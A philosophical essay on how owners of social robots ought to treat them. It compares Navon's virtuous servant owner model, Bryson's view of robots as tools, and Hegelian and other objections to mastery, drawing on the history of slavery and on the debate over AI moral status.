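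Diamond reads the same psalm in a way that makes it less useful to Navon. In his philosophical work, the *Guide of the Perplexed*, Maimonides cites the verse to show that God makes individuals of the same species equal at their creation. Diamond concludes that mastery over another human being goes against God's governance, and that the verse is therefore an argument against slavery itself. If Diamond is right, Maimonides' appeal to God's mercy depends on something that master and slave share and a robot lacks. Navon could reply that the sages also fed their animals first, so their mercy was not only for human beings, but animals, unlike robots, get hungry.

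Coeckelbergh's question about which things call for virtuous treatment also applies to Navon's argument. If the recipient's nature does not matter, Navon needs another reason why an owner should thank his robot but not his toaster. He can only point to how people respond to humanoids, so his argument, like that of Cappuccio and colleagues, depends on the particular owner.

### Kant's household servants

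Navon finds a similar model of mastery in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:284). Kant held that servants belong to the head of a household by a right that resembles a right to a thing. But he added, in a passage quoted in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, that when the head uses his servants, "he can never behave as if he owned them". Navon concludes that a person can be a master without acting like an owner.

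However, Kant's servants enter the household by agreement and can leave it. Because they are persons, the head of the household may not treat them as things. A robot's owner owns the robot, so he may treat it as property.

Kant's household was also less benign than Navon suggests. According to *Who is the Caregiver in Kant's Theory of Labour*, domestic service for Kant means handing over a whole person, body and mind, to meet somebody else's basic needs. This required a special contract to protect servants from abuse, but the contract still left them in subjection. Pascoe, in *Kant's Theory of Labour*, finds close links between slavery and domestic labour in Kant's political thought. At most, then, Kant shows that being a master need not determine how politely someone behaves. Navon has to go back to Kant's argument about animals for a reason to be polite to a robot.

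### The word "slave" as a reminder

Courtesy alone would not help the widow, and it might make her more attached to the robot. Navon's remedy is for owners to keep thinking of the robot as a slave. An owner who believed his robot was a real companion would have to admit that he owned and commanded a conscious being. Because he finds slaveholding repugnant, he would give up the belief and remember that the robot is a machine. Cappuccio and colleagues wanted to remove the resemblance to slavery, but Navon thinks its unpleasantness is useful.

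Navon weakens this remedy by recommending the word "servant" instead of "slave". He grants that "slave" offends people, and he prefers "servant" because it suggests a worker who wants to serve and whom a master can treat as an end. Joanna Bryson similarly explains in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that she means servants whom people own, not people whom they own. But "servant" is much less repugnant, and employing a servant is not a crime, so an owner who uses the word loses most of the shock that was supposed to remind him. If he says "slave", he gets used to a word that Navon himself says implies treating someone as a mere means.

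The reasoning is also a dangerous habit. The owner tells himself that the robot cannot have a mind, because otherwise he would be doing something terrible. Present robots have no minds, as far as anyone can tell, but the wickedness of an act is no evidence that one is not committing it. Theories of natural inferiority similarly let slaveholders avoid concluding that they were doing something terrible. If someone ever built a conscious robot, an owner used to reasoning this way would probably be slow to notice. That should worry Navon, who condemns the use of conscious robots as servants.

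Critics usually complain that the word "slave" is degrading, but Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk objected in 2020 that it humanises the machine. They argued that "slave" is a term for human beings, so anyone who applies it to a robot implicitly treats the robot as human and puts himself in the immoral position of a slaveowner. Navon replies that people humanise robots anyway and that the word does not add to this. He also welcomes putting owners in the position of slaveowners, because he thinks their discomfort will make them stop seeing the robot as human.

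The two replies are difficult to reconcile. If the word does not change how an owner sees his robot, it is unlikely to shock him, and if it does shock him, this is because he has briefly thought of the robot as an enslaved human being. In that case, Navon has conceded the objection and is relying on the owner to then realize that no such person exists. Some owners will, but others may enjoy being called a master.

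Navon admits that many or even most people may feel no repugnance. He says his model is for them too, as a kind of user manual, and that robots should object when their owners abuse them. He argues that a slave would cower, whereas such a robot would keep objecting and refuse to comply, so its owner could not be in the position of a slaveowner. His own sources count against this. Maimonides told masters to listen to their slaves' complaints, and the slaves who complained were still slaves. Frederick Douglass, whose autobiography Navon quotes, fought a farmer who tried to whip him and remained a slave for another four years. People are slaves because of the power others have over them, however bravely they behave. A robot that objects still belongs to its owner, who can switch it off.

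A robot that stands up for itself might restrain an abusive owner, but it may also seem more like a person than a robot that accepts everything, which would make the widow's mistake easier to make. If an owner feels no repugnance at the word "slave", Navon offers no other reminder that the relationship is not real.

Other critics worry about how the word "slave" affects people who hear it. Gregory Jerome Hampton fears that robot slaves will encourage racism. Navon sees no reason to expect this unless owners mistreat robots or the robots imitate people of a particular race. He adds that nobody accuses the makers of self-driving cars of slavery. That comparison shows that mindless machines can work for people without being wronged. But it also shows that companies can sell obedient machines without calling them slaves, and it does not answer a descendant of slaves who objects to hearing the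 word used for a household appliance.

### Two other ways to handle affection for robots

Navon says that carers, cleaners, teachers and hotel concierges all fit the role of servant. His model excludes only the role of companion, which he thinks society should prohibit. This is a large exclusion, because many social robots are built to be companions. Jordan Wales and Raffaele Rodogno have each proposed a way for people to feel affection for a robot without mistaking what it is, but Navon rejects both proposals.

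Wales (2020), in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, describes a dilemma close to Navon's. Owners of robots that seem to be persons may feel empathy for them and use them anyway, which is like slaveholding, or numb themselves to that empathy, which he calls "mild sociopathy". He suggests that owners let themselves feel the empathy and extend it to real people. He expects these robots to learn to behave like persons from the emails, text messages, books and bodily movements of strangers. When a robot's behavior moves its owner, the owner can think of the people whose words and gestures it reproduces. Wales bases this on Augustine, who taught that people should refer their joy in one another to God. In *The Icon and the Idol* (2023), he contrasts a robot that represents real persons, as an icon does, with one that takes their place, as an idol does.

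Navon calls the proposal utterly impractical. He says that even in religious life only truly devout people manage this sort of redirection, and that nobody will do it in the middle of everyday tasks. Wales compares the robot to a cookie, since someone eating a cookie can think of its baker. Navon thinks a child is a better comparison, since someone talking to a child cannot really concentrate on the child's parents.

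Wales could answer that the comparison with a child misses what is special about the robot, which repeats fragments of what other people have said and done. If a friend tells your late grandmother's favourite joke, you think of her without effort. He could also say that thinking about these people occasionally may be enough to correct an owner's view of the robot. Navon's remedy also requires reflection, and an owner who is too busy to think of strangers while asking for his coffee may also be too busy to think about slavery. But a remark that draws on millions of strangers' messages brings no particular person to mind, so thinking of the people behind it is harder than thinking of a grandmother or a baker.

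Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, asks whether people's affection for robot pets is sentimental. He compares it with people's responses to fictional characters. In a passage that Navon quotes, Rodogno says his sadness for Anna Karenina involves imagining her misfortunes without believing they happened. Similarly, an owner could enjoy a robot pet's welcome without believing it is happy to see him. If this is right, the owner has not deceived himself about the robot.

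Navon replies that our relationships with fictional characters are temporary and passive, and take place in our heads, whereas a robot moves around the house and responds to its owner for years. He adds that people take their relationships with robots seriously. Wales also rejects the comparison, arguing that empathy for a robot is involuntary, while reading a novel is a voluntary exercise of imagination.

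Fiction affects people more than these objections imply. People at a horror film flinch without deciding to, children act out stories with their dolls for hours, and some viewers follow the characters of a soap opera for decades. The book *Social Robots* develops the comparison into a "fictional dualism" model, in which a user adds a fictional character with wants and needs to a real machine. She can accept that a real machine is rolling across her carpet and treat only its happiness as fiction, so she does not have to imagine the physical relationship away, as Navon accuses Rodogno of trying to do.

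However, people can suffer the harms that concern Navon without holding a false belief. The widow might know that the robot's affection is fictional and still stop ringing her sister. Rodogno himself worries that widespread use of substitute companions could lead people to lose valuable forms of life that help define who they are.

### Frederick Douglass's mistress

Navon also has to explain a passage by Douglass that seems to count against any kind of mastery. In his 1845 autobiography, Douglass describes a mistress who at first treated him as she thought one human being should treat another. She gave bread to the hungry and wept for anyone who suffered. He writes that under slavery's influence "the tender heart became stone". He says slavery injured her as much as it injured him.

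*The Virtuous Servant Owner* explains a slave owner's cruelty in a way that allows for good masters. When Douglass arrived, his mistress did not yet understand that she was supposed to regard him as property, and that treating him as a human being was "not only wrong, but dangerously so". Navon argues that she became cruel because she accepted this rule, and that owning a slave would not have made her cruel by itself. Her society expected masters to secure obedience by force. A robot obeys because of its programming, so its owner never needs to force it and can follow better rules.

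Wales reads the same story as evidence that she became cruel as she got used to slaveholding. The passage fits both readings, because she was learning the rules and getting used to her power at the same time. Separating the two causes would require comparing her with people who held slaves for years under humane rules. Even then, one victim's account of one household could not show how masters generally develop.

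Her early kindness gives Navon some support. But the rule she learned grew out of mastery over an unwilling person. Douglass says that her husband stopped her from teaching him to read because reading would make him unfit to be a slave. Masters had reason to fear kindness because the people they held wanted to be free. It is therefore artificial to blame the rule and excuse the mastery that produced it.

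The story is weak evidence about robots whichever reading is right. A robot does not want to be free, so its owner has no similar reason to become harsh. Commanding a machine that always obeys may still be unsafe, and Cappuccio and colleagues worry about this lack of resistance. Navon partly shares that worry. He quotes Miller's warning about people who get used to having an absolute will, but answers that courtesy will keep the habit from forming.

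Some in Navon's tradition had less confidence in good masters. The Orthodox Union quotes the ancient sage Hillel, who warned that more maidservants bring more lewdness and more manservants bring more theft. Hillel was describing human servants, and robots will not steal. But the Orthodox Union concludes that people should have as few servants as possible, which goes further than asking masters to be polite.

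Another objection to kind masters, explained in an essay from Technology and Society, is that a master chooses to be kind and might stop at any moment, so his servants are always at his mercy. This is a strong reason not to accept even gentle slavery for human beings. The objection does not apply to robots, because a robot without a mind is not insecure when its owner is in a bad mood. Navon can therefore recommend kind mastery over robots without accepting it over people.

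### Courtesy towards an instrument

In his 2021 article, Navon asks the owner to regard the robot as an instrument and also to treat it as an end. Kant thought one could do both with a person. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home but can also respect him as someone with purposes of his own. A mindless robot has no purposes that matter to it, so an owner can only act as if it were an end. Navon could say this is harmless as long as the owner remembers he is pretending.

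Navon avoids some of this difficulty in his thesis by saying that the courtesy is for the sake of the owner's character. He calls this "informed virtuosity", and contrasts it with the "blind virtuosity" of people who are kind to robots without regard for authenticity. But his original dilemma returns in a new form. If an owner feels real gratitude when she thanks her robot, she is responding to it as someone who has done her a favour. If she reminds herself that nobody is there, her thanks are empty, and it is not clear that repeating them makes anyone more grateful. She might even come to thank people just as absent-mindedly. Navon admits that his model does not fully resolve the dilemma.

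In the case of robots, Maimonides' warnings against constant shouting and anger are easier to defend than his rules of politeness. A man who stops himself from shouting when his robot drops a plate is practising patience without pretending anything, because his anger is real even though the robot has no feelings. He could practise the same patience with a jammed printer. Saying "please" and "thank you" to a robot is harder to justify unless other people are listening.

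## The view that a robot is a tool and owners answer only to people

Navon asks an owner to remember that her robot is an instrument but still be courteous to it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, asks only that the owner remember it is an instrument. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people should build, sell and legally regard robots as slaves rather than as companions of equal standing. In Bryson's view, an owner has to answer to other people for what her robot does and for the time and money she spends on it, but she owes the robot nothing and need not treat it better than her other belongings.

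### What Bryson meant by "slaves"

Bryson argues that having servants is good and useful, provided nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also argues that it is right for people to own robots, but that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. From this last point she infers that it would also be wrong to build robots that really had the claims of persons.

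Robots appeal to Bryson partly because living as subordinates left human servants open to frustration and exploitation. Records from a set of British villages between 1574 and 1821 show servants in about 30% of households, at a time when cooking and cleaning for a family could keep two people busy for twelve hours a day. These servants deserved to pursue their own goals, whereas a robot has only the goals that people give it. Failing at a task would distress a robot only if someone programmed it that way, and Bryson sees no reason to do so.

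Bryson later regretted calling robots slaves in her title. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed human beings cannot be slaves, so she thought the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She later realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks.

She kept to the argument in a 2016 update to the same post. She agreed that nobody should own a being that matters morally, but pointed out that people will own whatever they manufacture, and concluded that they should not manufacture such beings. She regards the artificial workers of Čapek's *R.U.R.* as modified clones rather than robots. They would inherit apes' difficulty with subordination, so she thinks owning them would be unethical and would do them lasting damage.

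### The cost of caring about a robot

In the mid-1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. She thinks people are so unsure what makes someone a person that they treat anything that senses, remembers and speaks as one.

This generosity worries her because people have limited time and attention for relationships. To assess an owner's attachment to a robot, she would weigh the time and money he gives it, and what he gives up, against any benefit to him and to the people he might otherwise have spent time with. She suspects that radio, television and computer games already satisfy much of people's drive to socialise. A robot companion could be more tempting than any of these, because its owner can delete his embarrassing remarks from its memory and switch it off when he wants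 to go to bed early.

Bryson accepts that a strong attachment to a robot may do some people good, just as isolated elderly people tend to be healthier if they have a dog. But a widow who stops ringing her sister because she has a robot is losing the human contact that Bryson wants to protect.

The argument gives an owner a reason not to spend all his evenings or a large part of his income on a robot. It gives him hardly any reason to be rude, since saying "thank you" takes a second and costs nothing. Bryson is content for people to name and pet their robots, as long as most people know that robots are machines and spend on them roughly what their usefulness justifies. She notes that some people talk to their plants or doorknobs, and that their neighbours and relatives help them remember that plants don't understand. So an owner may be polite to his robot, but nobody has grounds to complain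 if he isn't.

Bryson also claims that humanising robots further dehumanises real people. This is a prediction about how attitudes to machines affect attitudes to people, like the claim that rudeness to robots carries over to humans. She supports it by argument rather than experiment, so a sceptic who wants long-term studies from Cappuccio and colleagues should want them from Bryson too.

### Who answers for the robot's actions

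When a tool causes damage, Bryson says, the fault usually lies with the person operating it, or with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She wants the same rule for robots, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Her example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well on most days. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch.

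Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the comparison others have made between a robot's owner and the owner of a domestic animal, who must pay for the damage if his horse bolts through a market. They accept that robots and animals have some things in common, which ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from the University of Bergen, lists as their otherness, their capacity to learn tasks, to help and to do harm, and the attachment people feel to them. But people create everything in a robot, including its capacity to learn, while an owner can only train a horse. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the law should treat robots as manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable. On this view, if a household robot knocks over a visitor, it is natural to look first at the company that built it,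 and then at what the owner taught it or told it to do.

The philosopher John Danaher doubts that the difference is so clear. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), he points out that teams build robots from existing parts and software, some of which nobody fully understands. He also describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by radio, using electrodes he had put in its brain. Nobody requires farmers to fit their bulls with such a device, probably because it would be cruel. Danaher infers that how much control we can demand of an owner depends on the moral status of what he owns. This seems right, and it helps the tool view, because we can insist that every robot has an off switch on the grounds that using it does not wrong the robot.

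Bryson says makers also have a duty to build robots that their owners have no obligations to. A robot's memories should be continuously backed up elsewhere and its body mass-produced, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a burning building. Robots should not look human if makers can avoid it. Owners should also have access to the program behind the robot's friendly manner, which would help them think of the robot as a machine.

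### Whether robots will go on feeling nothing

The tool view depends on the robot not being a moral patient. Johnson and Verdicchio say that animals suffer and robots do not, and that even if future robots have states that people call suffering, the word will only be a metaphor. Danaher replies that they assert this without arguing for it. He thinks behaviour is the best evidence of another being's feelings, since nobody can observe them directly, so a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal would deserve similar treatment. He does not claim that existing robots behave this way.

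In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long and colleagues (2024) see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. Bryson would answer that nobody should build such systems. This is sound advice if makers can tell which machines are conscious. If they cannot, a company might break her rule without knowing it, and its customers would go on treating a moral patient as a tool. The risk seems small for a present-day robot that fetches slippers. But the tool view depends on what the machines are like, so its defenders would have to check it again as the machines change.

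### Harm to people

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with Bryson that human well-being should come first, but object to calling robots slaves. They also think she concedes too much by discussing whether robots should have rights. On their account, being human means having a living body and dealing with the world through it, among other people. Tools become part of this life, as a cane does for a blind person, but they do not have such a life themselves. They conclude that a robot is not the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to.

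Birhane and van Dijk want ethicists to discuss the harm that machines already do. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described how a delivery robot that Starship Technologies operated for profit blocked the ramp she needed to get onto the pavement and left her trapped on the road. Birhane and van Dijk say that asking whether the robot has a right to use the pavement is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

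Their example from the home is the Roomba. People are fascinated by Sophia, a humanoid with rather basic abilities, but they hardly notice a vacuum cleaner whose camera and sensors can map their rooms. A social robot may have both an appealing face and a camera. If a man is rude to his robot over dinner while it records his guests, the guests have more reason to complain about the recording than about the rudeness.

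Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) add a legal argument in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They think the closest precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They also warn that companies could program their products to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for those products.

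This is a serious objection to legal rights for robots, but Cappuccio and colleagues do not want robots to have rights, and Navon does not base his rules of courtesy on rights. A problem can also be real even if another is more urgent. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) also warns that the robot-rights debate can displace concern for vulnerable people, but states that recognising this does not mean abandoning all inquiry into the moral status of machines.

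Birhane and van Dijk's position is partly compatible with the virtue views. They discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were hurting a man who was really an actor. The actor suffered no injustice, but some participants were badly shaken, and one searched the death notices for fear that he had killed the man. Birhane and van Dijk say that if people treat robots as slaves, the only possible victims are the person who has made himself a slave owner and perhaps society at large. Cappuccio and colleagues have a similar fear. The comparison with Milgram's experiments is imperfect because he deceived his participants, while a robot's owner knows it is a robot.

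### What an owner still has to answer for

Someone who accepts the tool view therefore keeps most of the responsibilities that people associate with owning a powerful machine. He has to prevent the robot from hurting visitors, think about what it records, and not neglect his family for it. He even has some reasons to take care of it. Bryson says owners should show a robot the ordinary decency they would show any artefact, and she compares smashing one to taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, which is legal, though people don't much approve of it. Birhane and van Dijk add that looking after a thing can be a way of respecting the people who made it or gave it as a present. For example, a man who kicks a robot to pieces in front of the daughter who bought it for him insults her.

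On the tool view, an owner has no duty to be kind or courteous to the machine, either for its own sake or for the sake of his character. Bryson says, as Kant said of animals, that we have obligations regarding robots "but not really to them". She hardly raises Kant's concern for the owner's character, though. She wonders whether people want robot companions because they would like a friend who never argues and whom they can boss around. If so, she writes, this narcissism is "probably mostly harmless". Cappuccio and colleagues think it could turn the owner into a petty tyrant.

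### Why a wise owner might still be kind

Defenders of the tool view can base an objection on practical wisdom. If a wise owner sees that her robot feels nothing, she might even be foolish to act as if it had feelings.

Besides replying that habits form below the level of reflection, Cappuccio and colleagues argue that an owner who trains herself out of her sympathy for a robot may lose some of her empathy and emotional intelligence. This is because people use the same tendency to see feelings in robots when they understand one another. Cappuccio and colleagues also argue that habits are so interconnected that it may be impossible to suppress a deeply rooted good one in a single area of life. They accept that suppression may be more practical in some situations.

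This last argument conflicts with their reply to Harman that dispositions may be consistent only locally. If so, a woman can presumably be unmoved by her robot and tender with her children. *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay from the British animal charity RSPCA, gives an example of selective feeling. Some communities that eat cows are appalled by the thought of eating horses, because of their social and cultural relationships with the two animals. But those communities may have become callous about cows, so the example doesn't show that selective feeling is harmless.

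The argument also misses much of what Bryson recommends. She wants owners to have accurate beliefs and to spend sensibly, and neither requires them to suppress their feelings. An owner may feel a twinge of pity as she switches off her robot and still recognise it for what it is. Makers could also design robots that provoke less sympathy. *Are robots like animals?* quotes Johnson and Verdicchio, who suggest restricting the design of robots if cruelty to them ever proved to make people crueller to each other. This remedy isn't available for animals, because nobody can redesign a dog not to suffer.

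#### The worker and the child

Cappuccio and colleagues illustrate their position with two imaginary cases. In one, they do not blame a worker for refusing to empathise with the old robots he dismantles or the new ones he kicks to test them. The robots look alive and react as living things would, but the work becomes routine and he gets used to seeing them as machines. His instructions also forbid him to develop the habits of a social relationship.

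In the other case, parents can no longer afford the upkeep of a robot dog that their child loves, and they ask the child to say goodbye to it. The authors think the parents should be careful, perhaps sparing the child the worst moments of the separation or holding a funeral for the dog. The child might learn something about loss, as children do when a living pet dies.

The worker's case seems to favour the tool view. He deals with robots as lifelike as anyone's, yet he learns to see them as machines. If he can do this and stay as kind to people as he was before, then people can lose their sympathy for robots without losing it for each other. But Cappuccio and colleagues say only that he is not to blame, and a blameless person may still be harmed, as when a soldier who follows lawful orders comes home numb. They do not say whether the worker is harmed, but if they are right that suppressing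 empathy does harm, he may be, and his employer ought to be concerned.

The child's case supports their advice about caution, but hardly supports kindness to robots in general. Bryson could agree with almost everything the parents do. On her view, they owe it to their child to be gentle, as they would if the child had lost a favourite teddy bear, but they owe the robot dog nothing. She might worry that a funeral would teach the child that the dog had been alive. She would probably also blame the company for making something for a child to love and then charging more for its upkeep than the family could pay. The objection from practical wisdom was about a wise adult, and a small child isn't expected to have that wisdom.

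A more important difference between the two cases is that the worker never becomes attached to his robots, while the child is already attached to the dog and has to give it up. Avoiding an attachment is plausibly easier and less harmful than breaking one. Most owners of social robots are in neither position. Unlike the worker, they live with a machine that invites affection every day, and unlike the child, they are adults who know what it is. We can't tell from either case whether such an owner can regard her robot as a machine without becoming a colder person.

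#### Evidence that could settle the dispute

In an experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, people who saw pictures of human and robot hands showed signs of empathy for both, but more for the human hands. This is a small clue that even quick, unreflective responses to people and robots may differ somewhat, although looking at pictures of hands is very different from living with a robot.

A better test would follow owners over time. Researchers could give the same social robot to several hundred households and randomly choose half of them for training in how it works. The trained owners might open it up, change its personality in the settings, and watch the program select its expressions of affection. After a year or more, the researchers would first need to check that the training had worked, for example by measuring whether trained owners hesitated less before switching the robot off when it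 begged them not to. If they hesitated as much as the untrained owners, they would have learned facts about robots without coming to see their own differently, and the study could not measure the harm done by that change in view.

If the training had worked, researchers would mainly need to compare how the two groups treated people. Questionnaires alone would not be enough, because people who are losing empathy may not notice. Relatives and colleagues who did not know which owners had received the training could report on the owners' patience and concern for others, and researchers could observe how readily the owners helped a stranger in distress. The study would have to be large, because a small one could miss a modest decline.

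Studying real workers like the one in the example would also be useful. Researchers could assess technicians before they start testing or dismantling lifelike robots and again some years later, and compare them with technicians who handle washing machines. Assessing them only afterwards would be misleading, because people who are easily upset may never apply for a job that involves kicking robots.

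Danaher expects that it will be very hard to get good evidence on how people's interactions with robots affect their interactions with each other. But the results could change minds on both sides. If the trained owners were as warm towards people as the others, Cappuccio and colleagues would have much less reason to warn against suppressing sympathy for robots. If they had become colder towards their families, Bryson would have a reason to change her advice, because it would be harming the people she wants to protect.

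## The view that no one should be a robot's master

Bryson, Navon, and Cappuccio and colleagues disagree about how people should treat their robots, but none of them objects to every kind of robot servant. Other philosophers think that people should not be robots' masters at all. Some argue that mastery is bad for the master, even when the servant has no mind. Others argue that if future robots have interests of their own, people would wrong them by building them to serve.

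### Hegel's master and slave

The argument that mastery harms the master owes much to Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel begins with someone who is sure of his independence but has nothing outside himself to confirm it. Only another self-conscious being can do that, by recognising him as free. When two such people meet, they fight, and each risks his life to show that he is not attached to it. If one dies, the survivor has proved his courage but has no one to recognise him. The struggle produces a lasting result only if one fears death enough to give in and become the other's slave.

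The master then seems to have everything he wanted. The slave acknowledges him and also works for him. Most things take work before people can use them, since fields need ploughing and meat needs cooking. The master puts the slave between himself and these things, so that the slave does the work and the master only enjoys the results.

But the master is not satisfied by recognition from someone he no longer regards as free, and Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The master is also less independent than he thought, since he is a master only while somebody serves him, and he deals with the world only through the slave's work. Rousseau had already written that a man who believes himself the master of others is more a slave than they are.

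Meanwhile, the slave discovers, through the things he makes, that he has a mind of his own. Fear for his whole existence has already shaken his attachment to everything he took for granted. He then has to work on things that he may not consume, so he must hold back his own desires, and Hegel describes labour as "desire restrained and checked". What the slave makes lasts, whereas the master's satisfaction vanishes as soon as he has eaten.

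Scholars disagree about whether Hegel's passage on the master and slave concerns social life at all. According to the Cambridge Blog, some take the two figures to represent parts of a single mind, and Hegel's word *Knechtschaft* need not mean slavery, although his bondsman has no rights and no contract. Hegel was certainly not writing about household machines, and a robot differs from his slave because it does not gain the skill and self-knowledge that the master misses. When a robot does the work, nobody in the house learns anything from it.

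### What the master wants

*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), a critical paper on Hegel's argument, argues that Hegel's master fails only because he wants recognition, which a slave cannot give him. The paper draws on Frantz Fanon, who wrote about colonial rule. Fanon's master laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him rather than recognition. Like Fanon's master, someone who buys a robot to clean the floors wants work, and he gets it. Someone who buys a companion robot because he longs for admiration is closer to Hegel's master.

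A master can also find recognition elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares Hegel's master to a celebrity who despises his fans and therefore cannot respect himself for being admired by them. But *What's Wrong with the Master?* points out that this celebrity could befriend another celebrity and despise the fans with him. Allen Wood similarly notes that members of a privileged group can recognise one another as persons while treating outsiders as nonpersons.

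Hegel's argument is depressing when applied to human beings, but reassuring for the owners of mindless robots. A woman who gives orders to her robot all day can spend the evening with friends who tell her when she is wrong, so Hegel gives her no reason to get rid of the robot. His argument has more force against a man who sees nobody but his robot. That man resembles the tyrant in Plato's *Republic*, who is always somebody's master or slave and never anyone's friend.

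The paper mainly concludes that mastery is wrong because the master dominates another person, whether or not this makes him happy. Human slavery was wrong because it failed to respect human beings, and it would have been just as wrong if it had been the most profitable system available. This seems right, but it makes Hegel's argument harder to use against owning robots. If mastery is wrong because it dominates a person, this objection does not apply to the owner of a mindless robot, and the only objection left is that mastery may be bad for the owner himself. The paper accepts that mastery can be bad for a master, because he misses relationships in which people rely on one another and are open to being hurt.

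Some people become attached to the robots that serve them rather than contemptuous of them. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* applies Hegel's ideas to soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. Such a soldier has the problem Bryson feared, because he could die for a machine that feels nothing.

### Coeckelbergh's tragedy of the master

Hegel's remarks about work apply to robots more easily than his remarks about recognition do. In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem with robots and artificial intelligence is that we will remain their masters, not that they will enslave us, as an old warning says. In his view, as machines do more and more for us, we will become vulnerable because we depend on them, and alienated because they stand between us and nature.

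Coeckelbergh does not count a master's supervision of his machines as work, by which he means mixing one's labour with nature. Repairing a machine does count, and it gives the master practical knowledge that he would not get from watching a screen. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot remains closer to nature than one who hands over the whole task, because the actions are still largely hers. Remote control can also bring people closer to things they could not otherwise reach, such as the surface of another planet, though they still depend heavily on the equipment.

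Suppose a man's robot cooks all his meals for ten years. He forgets how to tell when an onion is done, and when the robot breaks down, he eats cereal. This is a loss, but he may not mind it much. A social robot, unlike a dishwasher, can also take over caring for his family. If it settled his children's quarrels and sat with his mother when she was ill, the loss would be worse, because he would get less practice at comforting people and they would lose his company.

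Navon replies in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* that all automation brings dependence and alienation, and that we would suffer them just as much if we thought of robots as companions. He regards them as something we must accept in order to be free of our burdens.

Navon is right that the name makes no difference. A man whose robot cooks for him forgets how to cook whether he calls it his servant or his friend. Coeckelbergh's argument also applies to machines that nobody would call servants, so it is not really an objection to commanding something humanlike. But Navon's reply only defends thinking of the robot as a servant. It does not show that having the robot is worth the loss of skill, which is no smaller because other machines cause it too.

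People can also choose which tasks to automate. Someone can let a machine wash the sheets and still cook for her friends. Few people who own a washing machine miss what they learned from scrubbing clothes, but a parent should hardly want to be relieved of comforting a frightened child. So whether automation is worth the loss depends on the task.

The depth of the dependence also matters. *What's Wrong with the Master?* gives the example of a man who regularly throws litter into a woman's garden. He depends on her in the sense that he could not do this without her garden, but it would be silly to criticise him for being dependent. A master who lives off a slave's labour depends on the slave more seriously, although the master may still be able to do the work himself. A robot's owner may begin in this position and gradually lose the ability to manage alone. He then also depends on the company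 that made the robot, which might raise its prices or go bankrupt.

Coeckelbergh himself questions whether we should think about technology in terms of masters and slaves, though he thinks these terms still help draw attention to problems between human beings, such as unemployment and unequal power. His worries give an owner good reasons to keep doing some things for himself and to learn how the robot works, but weaker reasons to have no robot at all.

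### Miller and Jefferson on the master's will

Lantz Fleming Miller objects to giving robots orders, regardless of what happens to the owner's skills. In a 2017 passage that *The Virtuous Servant Owner* quotes, he argues that using machines as slaves strengthens a will that disregards everything else, and gets the owner used to treating the world as "a place in which your will is absolute". Unlike Cappuccio and colleagues' worry about deferential robots, Miller's objection would apply even to a robot that obeyed without flattering anyone.

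Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves himself, wrote in Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia* that masters constantly treat their slaves with violent passion and despotism. He observed that children see their parents rage at slaves, copy them, and grow up practised in tyranny. He thought only a prodigy could keep his manners and morals intact in these conditions. He added that slavery destroys the masters' industriousness, because in a warm climate nobody will work for himself if he can make another person do it. Hegel later made a similar point about the master who enjoys things without working on them.

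Jefferson nevertheless went on owning slaves until he died, so a master can understand what his position does to people and still keep it. His remarks about violent passion are less relevant to robots because, like Douglass, the slaves in Virginia were people who wanted to be free. His remarks about children are easier to apply.

Tools are supposed to obey, and nobody worries that a carpenter's complete command of his hammer will make him a despot. Miller therefore has to explain why commanding a humanlike machine is different. He could say that a robot imitates a person giving in, so its owner practises overruling someone, whereas the carpenter is only moving an object. This is plausible if the owner enjoys hearing his robot say "yes, sir", but less so if giving it an order feels to him like pressing a switch.

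An owner can also be right to think that his robot will do whatever he says. He is mistaken only if he expects the same from his wife, and we need evidence to know how often owners do that. Miller could avoid the need for evidence by arguing that it is bad to relish absolute command even over a machine. But that is an objection to an attitude the owner may not have. It gives someone who notices that he enjoys being obeyed a good reason to give up his robot, but much less reason to someone who only wants his shirts ironed.

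### Robots that could be wronged

A robot has interests of its own if things can go well or badly for it, for example because it can suffer. If people ever build such robots, critics will no longer have to show that mastery harms the master.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible machines, with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering, would deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings. They reason that one being can deserve more consideration than another only if the two differ in some relevant way, and that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from us in any relevant way. They do not claim that anyone has built such a machine or soon will.

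They hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on a being's moral status. Whether a being is made of flesh or silicon matters only through its effect on how the being thinks, feels and relates to others. Suppose surgeons replace a small damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her mind in exactly the same way. She surely keeps her rights. If surgeons could repeat this until none of her original brain was left, she would be wholly artificial and would still have those rights.

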